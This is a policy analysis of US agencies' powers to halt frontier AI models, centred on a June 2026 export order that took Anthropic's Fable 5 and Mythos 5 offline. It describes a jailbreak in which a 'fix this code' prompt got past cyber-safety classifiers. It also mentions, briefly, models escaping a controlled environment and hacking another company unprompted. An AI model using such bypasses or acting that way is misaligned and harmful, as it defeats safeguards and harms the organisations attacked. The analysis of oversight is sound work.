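# Federal agencies and the halting of frontier AI models: the staff, access, powers and institutions that oversight needs

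## The federal bodies involved and what halting a model means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of private companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build these models. The abilities that make a model useful to a software engineer can also make it useful to someone breaking into a hospital's network. Several US agencies have parts of the job of monitoring frontier models and stopping any that become too dangerous to run, but no single agency has all of it. Two events in the summer of 2026 drew attention to how the agencies' roles fit together. In June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to take two models offline, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). In July two members of Congress introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House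 of Representatives, 2026), which would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order such shutdowns.

### Weights, and who holds them

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, a process called inference. Anyone who wants to stop a model therefore has to know where its weights are.

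A hosted model's weights are stored on servers that belong to the developer or a cloud company. Users send requests over the internet and get answers back, but never receive the weights. The operator can cut off one customer or all of them. Most of the leading American models are hosted.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download a copy and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. The Chinese company Z.ai released such a model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has since assessed it, according to the centre's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. The centre, which now goes by that name (CAISSI for short), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A federal order might keep American cloud companies from offering GLM-5.2, but it would not affect a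 copy already running on a private machine in another country.

Deployment to the public also differs from use inside the company. A developer runs a new model on its own machines before any customer sees it, first to test it and then often to write code or do research. Cutting off customers doesn't stop this internal use, and a government that watches only public releases will miss some of the cases that matter most. Models can do harm at this stage. The AI Kill Switch Act followed OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken out of a controlled environment and hacked another company without human direction, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. The National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) also warns that AI agents can take harmful actions nobody intended during development and testing as well as after release.

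### Halts and smaller measures

A halt is a government-ordered stop to running a model or providing access to it, for some or all users. A company can close a model to every customer and still use it internally, so the *AI Kill Switch Act* lists stopping inference and ending user access as separate actions that a company must be able to perform.

The bill also contains a useful list of graduated measures, the steps short of a full halt:

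- slowing the model down, by cutting the rate at which it answers, the access users have or the computing power it gets;
- disabling or restricting one capability, which might mean blocking its use of hacking tools while leaving it able to draft letters;
- suspending a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- suspending the model for a time;
- moving an operation that depends on the model to a backup system or to an earlier version.

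Reverting to an earlier version of a model can accompany a shutdown as well as serve as a milder alternative to one. If a power company or a hospital relies on a model, switching it off can itself cause harm, and the bill would require DHS to consider that risk when writing its rules.

An order that restricts only some users can lead to a full halt if the company cannot reliably tell those users from the rest. The June order applied only to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

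### Four parts of capacity

To halt a model well, an agency needs information about what the model can do and has done, the judgement to tell whether that amounts to a serious danger, the legal power to order a halt, and the means to have the order carried out. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, divides the government's task into situational awareness, agile policymaking and incident response. That division suits AI policy in general, but the four-part one is more helpful for a halt because an agency can easily have one part and lack another.

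CAISSI gets information about models by evaluating them under voluntary agreements with their developers, but nothing in its published list of tasks gives it the legal power to order a company to do anything.

The director of the NSA decides which models cross a classified threshold of hacking ability, but developers choose whether to submit their models, so the agency is not guaranteed the information it needs to decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a major developer may decline to do so.

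The Commerce Department had the legal power to act, or at least acted as if it did, but it gave outsiders no reasoning they could examine. Anthropic said the June letter contained no specific details of the security concern, and the government did not publish the order, as Just Security noted in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Officials may have had good evidence, but the order took effect without their having to show it.

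Of everything a halt requires, the government is least likely to own the means to carry it out. According to Egan and colleagues, the private sector held almost 94 percent of American AI computing power in 2025, so in practice the federal government would halt a hosted model by instructing a company's engineers to do it. For an open-weight model, there may be nobody to instruct. CAISSI could finish its assessment of GLM-5.2, but no finding, however alarming, would have given any agency a way to withdraw the model.

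### Who does what

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set much of the present division of labour. It introduces the term "covered frontier model" for a model that passes the classified hacking threshold. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out its use as authority for a mandatory licence.

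| Body | Work that bears on frontier models | Hold over a private developer |
|---|---|---|
| DHS, through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Protects civilian federal networks; helps to design the classified tests and the voluntary access scheme | Its binding directives apply to civilian federal systems; the AI Kill Switch Act would add a shutdown power |
| CAISSI, in the Commerce Department | Runs unclassified evaluations of hacking, biological and chemical risks; serves as industry's main point of contact | Voluntary agreements |
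| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department | Runs export controls, which restrict what foreign countries and foreign nationals may receive | Licences and orders under export-control law |
| National Security Agency (NSA), in the Defense Department | Decides which models are covered frontier models; advises developers on security | Voluntary access before release |
| Energy Department's national laboratories | Supply scientific expertise and computing; their department works with CAISSI on evaluation methods | None of their own |
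| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Enforces the general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices | Can demand documents and testimony, and go to court over unlawful practices |
| White House | Coordinates the agencies; its cyber and science advisers consult on the threshold | Acts through executive orders and the agencies' powers |

The order gives the central technical decision to the NSA, an intelligence agency. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly lead the design of the tests and the access scheme, while NIST, CAISSI's parent, is only consulted. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, two roles that regulators often keep separate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to this combination and to the lack of an outside expert in a position to catch mistakes.

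Outsiders know little about how the scheme works. Officials finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Later in August, the NSA's deputy director declined to name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Judging by the headline, the agency wants access to every AI model, which a voluntary scheme cannot guarantee.

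The Energy Department has a smaller and less defined role. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs its secretary, along with defence and intelligence chiefs, to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this could include joint testing. The most prominent AI assignment of the department's laboratories is the separate Genesis Mission, which the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes as a programme of AI for science.

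President Trump announced a new White House body, the "Super Intelligence Force", on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Its task is to coordinate federal AI policy and dealings with industry, and neither role gives it the power to halt a model.

### The testing centre's three names

CAISSI began in 2023, under President Biden, as the AI Safety Institute. Its purpose was to define the risks of AI systems and offer guidance on reducing them, according to a summary in PubKGroup's *Commerce Rebrands Its AI Safety Institute*. In August 2024, a date given in EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025), it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. In June 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name and made it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,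 or CAISI. NIST (2025) described the new centre as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing and research. A few days earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that people wanted somewhere to go to learn whether a model was safe, but that "we're not going to regulate it", as ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports. The centre got its third name in the autumn of 2026, after a presidential order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes the order. The mission barely changed this time, and the centre's page today lists the duties that ETCentric listed in 2025 in almost the same words.

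The centre's position has changed more than its duties. It has no permanent director. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, cites two former government officials who said that the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. The story also says that the centre has stopped publishing its research, but guidance still appears. For example, NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft on measuring how much AI adds to what a person could do without it. By August, Congress was asking why the centre's reports on how safely particular models performed had stopped appearing. Such reports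 would help the public judge whether a given model should be halted.

### From warning to restart

In October 2026 the centre and two of its sister agencies published advice for companies on handling AI agents that act outside their instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) divides the work into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The advice is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Notifying the government is the ninth of its ten practices. For an agency, that notice may be where the work begins. A company can also switch off its own model on a suspicion, whereas an agency has to reach a decision it can defend and then find a lawful way to impose it. Seen from the government's side, a halt takes six steps:

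1. Learn of the danger, whether from the developer, from the agency's own access to the model, or from someone the model has harmed.
2. Test the model, to find out whether the reported behaviour is real and how far it goes.
3. Decide whether the evidence justifies a halt or some smaller measure, given what stopping the model would cost the people who rely on it.
4. Order the company, or every company that runs the model, to act.
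5. Verify that the model has stopped where the order says it must, which may include copies that customers never see.
6. Restore service once the danger has passed or the developer has dealt with it. In the June case this step came after 18 days, when Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that it would begin restoring access the next day, in a notice that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced.

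## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and by Friday night it had switched both off under a government order. This was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Officials ordered the halt about a day after hearing of a danger, so the case shows which of the six steps get done when time is short.

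Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that hunt for flaws in their own software before attackers find them. Fable 5 was available to everyone. Its safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that might help with a cyberattack, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. One that worked broadly on Fable 5 could give any customer something close to Mythos 5.

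### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic's relations with the administration were already poor. The company had refused Pentagon contract terms that did not rule out using its models in autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labelling it a supply chain risk, and Anthropic was challenging the label in court. The company and the administration then quarrelled over Glasswing. Officials approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China.

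Officials considered export controls at that point but held off after Anthropic cut the company's access, according to Duncan (2026) in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*. The NSA was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable came out, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. Some officials were therefore considering controls before anyone reported a jailbreak.

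In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic says the company told the government several times when Fable would launch, and nobody objected. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards and reported it to the company. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. Two sources familiar with Amazon gave this account to Herrera and Nolan. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

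Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 p.m., by the company's account, they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model abroad or to any foreign person anywhere. According to Duncan, Lutnick cited a power to control technology that a foreign military or intelligence agency might obtain.

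The order's text covered only foreign users, but Lutnick seems to have intended a complete shutdown. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him that the company could no longer keep the model available, Lutnick replied, "That's the point", according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

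### The government's account and Anthropic's

Amazon's report is not public. The fullest description comes from Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, whom Anthropic asked to read it. Moussouris writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers took open-source code with known flaws, and new code with flaws they had planted, and asked Fable 5 to review it for security issues. Fable refused, but when they then asked it to "fix this code", it did. They turned the output into scripts that test whether a repair works, which took several further steps by hand.

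An attacker might use the same method on someone else's software. thezvi explains that comparing the repaired code with the original would show where the flaw had been. Anthropic later confirmed that in one case Fable also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

| Point in dispute | The administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the jailbreak? | It gave access to a working cyberweapon, according to the presidential adviser David Sacks | It was narrow and turned up a few minor flaws that people already knew about |
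| Could other public models do the same? | No other model passes the bar that Mythos set, an official told Axios | Less capable models, including a Chinese one, found the same flaws |
| Did Anthropic refuse a fix? | Amodei declined either to fix the bypass or to withdraw the model, according to Sacks | Officials gave it 90 minutes and no details of the threat, a company source told Axios |

On the second point, the official meant everything the underlying model can do, while Anthropic meant what Amazon's technique got out of it. Anthropic has the better evidence on the narrower question. It gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration. However, Anthropic ran the test itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

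About 100 security professionals took a similar view in an open letter described in Fortune (2026). They wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris notes that her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report, so their support counts for less than it would if they had.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a simulated multi-stage attack, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed in two of ten tries and the earlier Mythos Preview completed in three. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, cites those figures in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* to argue that the ability was already spreading. Ten tries is a small sample, and Mythos 5 is a later model, so the official may still have been right about it.

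The administration also has a better argument than any its officials made in public. thezvi, who thinks the order was a blunder, lays out the argument that a safeguard failure matters even when it does little harm. If the prompt "fix this code" gets past the classifiers on an easy file, it might also get past them on a hard one, where only a Mythos-class model would find the flaw.

thezvi also describes how to check. Take real, unpatched software in which Mythos has found a hole that weaker models miss. Give someone Fable and the Amazon technique, without telling them where to look, and compare their results with those of people using the weaker models. Anthropic says the technique exposed no Mythos-level ability, but it has published no experiment of this kind, and neither has the government. What Amazon demonstrated looks minor. How far its method could have gone is still unknown.

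Anthropic's and Sacks's accounts of the refusal can both be true, though Krikorian argues they cannot. Anthropic says the government offered it only verbal evidence, and a company can still decline to withdraw a product on that basis. Nobody disputes that Fable stayed up through Friday afternoon. The disagreement is over whether there was a fix for Anthropic to refuse. Moussouris thought the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed without making the model worse for defenders. Within three weeks Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. So a partial fix was possible, with roughly the drawback she predicted, but it could hardly have been made in 90 minutes. thezvi still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down when officials asked and argued with them afterwards.

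The administration's motives are less clear. Sacks wrote that it acted "reluctantly" and denied that the order was linked to its earlier disputes with Anthropic (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Tom's Hardware also summarises a Semafor report in which a source said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials never raised this suspicion in the talks about the jailbreak.

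Accounts of the phone call are also uncertain. The Financial Times reported that Jassy spoke to officials on Friday and raised only general worries about frontier models. An anonymous source told thezvi that the White House had asked Amazon to test Fable. This would mean the government went looking for the problem rather than just hearing about it, but the claim rests on one unnamed person. The Amazon report and any government assessment would settle much of this, though neither is public.

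### Who carried out each step

Officials learned of the danger by telephone from a private company. Amazon's researchers had the expertise to find the flaw, and its chief executive reported the finding to the Treasury Secretary, who was leading the response to Mythos because cyberattacks threaten the financial system. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, objects that a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary set off the affair. Rivalry is a weak explanation for the call, because Amazon was also one of Anthropic's largest investors and stood to lose by the shutdown. His objection to the route holds whatever Amazon's motive, because technical detail can easily get lost between two people who are not specialists.

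There is no public evidence that any federal tester checked Amazon's claim before the letter went out. According to Anthropic, the government had helped to red-team Fable's safeguards before launch by deliberately attacking them. That work could not have covered a report that reached officials only a day before the order.

In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISSI's job. In the answers reported by S&P Global (2026), he did not say that the centre had tried the Amazon technique beforehand.

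CAISSI researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic, which gives no date for the work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* places the review before the US lifted the controls. If Anthropic reports the finding fairly, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had justified the halt.

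The centre has not published its account. Officials had told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the June executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Either federal agencies tested the claim only after the halt, or they tested it before and officials have not disclosed it.

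White House officials and Bessent decided to cut off access, and President Trump approved the decision soon afterwards, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). Kessler confirmed that there was no interagency review and said the law did not require one for this kind of letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences, therefore gave no formal sign-off. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the executive order signed ten days earlier gave Commerce only a consultative role in classified testing. It also doubts that the Treasury has the expertise to lead on AI risk.

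Officials offered Anthropic one milder option, which was to fix the bypass. When that failed, they went straight to a ban on both models. The jailbreak makes it hard to explain why they included Mythos 5. Its users were trusted partners who already had the model with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable's safeguards gave them nothing new. thezvi makes this point and sees no reason for taking Mythos down. The earlier quarrel over who was on the Glasswing list might be a reason, though no official has said so publicly.

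Issuing the order went more smoothly than any other step. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without public notice or comment. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lawyers disagree about whether export law covers a hosted model at all, but Anthropic complied within five hours and argued its case outside court.

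Anthropic's own engineers then switched the models off. Customers could tell immediately that they had lost access, but nobody outside the company could see whether its foreign employees, whom the order also covered, had stopped using the models internally. The published accounts of the case mention no federal check.

### Lifting the controls

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, and by Tuesday the talks had ended with the controls still in place. Officials reportedly insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, but many specialists told Herrera and Nolan that no model has such guardrails.

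Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply it to a select group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). This resembled Anthropic's original arrangement, in which only trusted partners had Mythos. A similar restriction was probably possible on 12 June, since the company already knew who its Glasswing partners were.

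The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had its new classifier, which sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier recognises one technique, as Tom's Hardware points out, and leaves Fable's underlying abilities as they were. Anthropic had also made several commitments:

- to give government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with company staff working alongside them;
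- to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks;
- to set aside computing power for government testing and research;
- to work with other developers on a shared, voluntary security standard.

Anthropic began drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others could find the method. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. Officials had no such agreed scale in June and published no test that Fable had to pass before returning. Lutnick wrote on X only that the two weeks' work with Anthropic had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

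Counts of how long the disruption lasted differ because the legal restriction ended before the outage did. The controls ran for 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. Anthropic says customers got Fable back on 1 July, after 19 days, though Rasser dates their return to 30 June, when the controls ended. The organisations on the approved Mythos list waited about two weeks.

### Costs and criticism

Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had been able to use the model it recalled. One business customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June and told the court that losing access was eroding its viability as a company, according to Rasser. Security teams lost a tool they had only begun to use. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration in both the cybersecurity and technology industries. Krikorian's account of the earlier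 Mythos Preview gives some idea of what defenders stood to lose. Mozilla's Firefox team fixed 271 bugs that the model had found, all in a single release, though he acknowledges that most such bugs do not provide a working route for an attack.

Allies also lost access. Britain's prime minister asked for an exemption for British users and the administration refused, according to press reports that thezvi quotes. Some problems continued after the halt ended, because the stricter classifier also interferes with legitimate work. Moussouris complained afterwards of "trigger-happy guardrails" that hold defenders back while their adversaries carry on.

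Five Democratic senators warned in a letter of 3 August (U.S. Senate, 2026) that unpredictable shutdowns would push customers towards Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the order. The timing suggests a link, but other news could have moved the shares. More usefully, they asked the administration which officials judge a model's risk, how a company can rebut a finding, and how the government tells an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. Two Republicans and two Democrats in the House had already asked what analysis came before the controls.

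The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls depend on physical checkpoints and that a cloud service has none. A user can disguise their location, and nothing in the order stopped an American from passing Fable's answers to a foreigner. This is a fair criticism of the order as written, but a much weaker one if officials wanted the models offline for everyone. R Street also objects that the administration imposed mandatory approval on one disfavoured company just after disclaiming it for new models.

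EFF, the digital rights group, shares the complaint about selective treatment and suspects retaliation. In the 1990s it helped establish in court that software code is a form of speech, and it thinks limits on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concern. EFF accepts that real cybersecurity risks might justify limited rules, provided they apply evenly.

On selective treatment, an administration official told Axios that only Mythos had crossed the line and that any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration. On process, Kessler told the House committee that the government makes independent assessments and that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools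 at our disposal" if they stay outside the scheme.

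## Legal powers to order a halt, in force and proposed

Congress has never passed a law for halting an AI model. The Commerce Department took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 using the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is meant to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign adversaries. Many lawyers doubt that this Act covers a hosted model, and no court has settled the question. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would give DHS a specific power to halt AI models, but as drafted it probably would not have applied to either of the two incidents its sponsors cite.

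### How an "is informed" letter works

Under most export controls, BIS puts an item on a published list, and a company applies for a licence to send it to a restricted destination. An "is informed" letter, the kind that Lutnick sent to Anthropic, binds one company immediately, without a prior listing. Commerce usually aims these letters at sales to particular customers, and a public rule often follows, according to Just Security. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the chipmaker Nvidia received such letters as recently as 2025.

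Hosted models are in constant use, so the requirement cuts off everyone it covers until Commerce grants the company a licence. Lutnick also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used its emerging-technology power before.

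Neither provision fits the order well. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreign person, including Canadians. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the worry about foreign spies a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds. The emerging-technology power comes with a procedure, and in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process they read the statute to require. Kessler later answered that this kind of letter needs no interagency review, a position that is easier to defend for the military-intelligence rule than for the emerging-technology power.

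Commerce can also relax a control by letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that a second letter allowed the partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June by lifting the licence requirement for a list of named organisations. It also exempted those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Officials can therefore use these letters for graduated measures. Also on 26 June, another developer announced that it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Mayer Brown mentions no formal order in that case, and a request may have been enough after what had happened to Anthropic.

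### Whether remote use of a model is an export

Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". It is unclear whether giving someone access to a hosted model counts as a "release", because users never receive its weights or source code.

BIS's past statements suggest that this is not a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts that in 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology to anyone. BIS had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions are still on its website, according to Mayer Brown. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act,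 which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill would have little purpose if BIS clearly had that power already, though legislators sometimes act only to remove doubt.

Rozenshtein nevertheless found Commerce's authority plausible, in an article published the day before Bloomberg printed the letter. How plausible it is depends on what the government is controlling.

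The weights fit the rules most easily, since they are the technology itself. A control on weights would leave ordinary customers alone and mainly affect a developer's foreign staff, who could be a large group. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading laboratories at up to 70 percent. Some of them will be citizens or permanent residents, whom the rules do not count as foreign. But Rozenshtein points out that the rest may include researchers who could fix the problem the government is worried about.

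Commerce could argue instead that some of a model's answers are technology. Export law defines the term to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so working attack code might qualify. This is probably the government's best argument, because an answer plainly reaches the user. However, Lutnick's letter controlled the models rather than particular answers, and it did not identify which controlled items the models would help anyone develop or use. Most of Fable's answers are harmless, so a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if the safeguards could not hold back the dangerous ones. The legal argument therefore depends on how serious the jailbreak was.

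The broadest argument is that any access to a model gives the technology away, because users can distill it by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained of Chinese laboratories doing this. In reply, Harvard Law Review compares distillation to working back from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, to the source code. A skilled engineer can sometimes do this, yet giving object code to a foreign national in the United States is not a deemed export. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's replies a release. Distillation also requires many questions, so it is a better reason to block suspicious accounts than to ban every foreign user.

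On balance, the case against treating ordinary remote use as an export is stronger. BIS could improve its position by publishing a control. Mayer Brown suggests using a category that the bureau keeps for items not yet on its main list, which would at least tell all developers what technical thresholds concern the government. Publication would address the secrecy, but it would not make a prompt and a reply count as a release.

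Even if a court sided with Commerce on all of this, Commerce could restrict only foreigners' access. The June order became a full halt only because Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from the rest. A developer that could check nationality could keep a dangerous model running for Americans. Export law is weaker still against open-weight models, because the rules exempt software that is already widely available. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic might have invoked this exemption for Fable, but it suits an open-weight model much better, since anyone can download one.

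### The Legion lawsuit and the major questions doctrine

Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over losing Fable 5, came closest to getting a ruling. It makes software for lawyers, and its developers include Canadians working from Canada, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Its complaint asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It also argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and the law on emergency economic powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

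The court never ruled because Legion dropped the suit after customers got their access back, as its law firm notes in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Few lawsuits reach judgment in 18 days, so Commerce can impose and lift a control like this one several times before any judge rules on it.

Export-control decisions are also harder to challenge because the 2018 Act exempts them from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people usually use to ask a court to overturn an agency's decision as unreasonable. Challengers can still argue mainly that the agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

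The major questions doctrine could help with a claim of the first sort. The doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, requires an agency that asserts a power of vast economic and political significance to point to clear authorisation from Congress. The June order looks vulnerable because Commerce claimed a new power under an existing statute, used it to withdraw a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and did so while Congress was considering a bill to grant much the same power.

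The government would have decent answers. Judges tend to defer more to the executive on national security, and the order covered one company's products for less than three weeks. Congress also wrote the emerging-technology provision for things that did not yet exist, so novelty is a weaker objection here than under most statutes. But the provision concerns exports, and it does not clearly state that answering a question over the internet is an export.

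### Emergency economic powers and consumer protection

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. Harvard Law Review notes that the Treasury already uses the Act to stop Americans from providing certain cloud-based services to Russia. In this respect, the Act goes further than export law. A president could probably use it to cut off a hostile foreign group's access to an American model.

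The International Emergency Economic Powers Act would be poorly suited to a general halt. The Berman Amendment, which Congress added to the Act, bars controls on "informational materials", and Legion argued that Fable and its answers are such materials. The Act also gives no obvious way to stop an American company from serving Americans, or to shut down a model that has gone wrong but has no foreign connection. Courts may also read the Act narrowly. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that it does not authorise tariffs.

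The FTC can act without a foreign connection. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. If a developer advertised safeguards that it knew did not work, the FTC could call that deceptive. If it kept selling an AI agent that was emptying its customers' bank accounts, the FTC could call that unfair and ask a federal court for an injunction.

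The FTC has banned a company's use of AI before. In December 2023 it announced a settlement that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. By the FTC's account, Rite Aid used the technology from 2012 to 2020, so the ban came roughly three years after the company stopped. A court can act much faster on an emergency request, but the FTC would still have to persuade a judge that consumers were at risk. A model that helps foreign spies, or one that a developer runs only on its own machines, may not injure any consumer in the sense the law requires.

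### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

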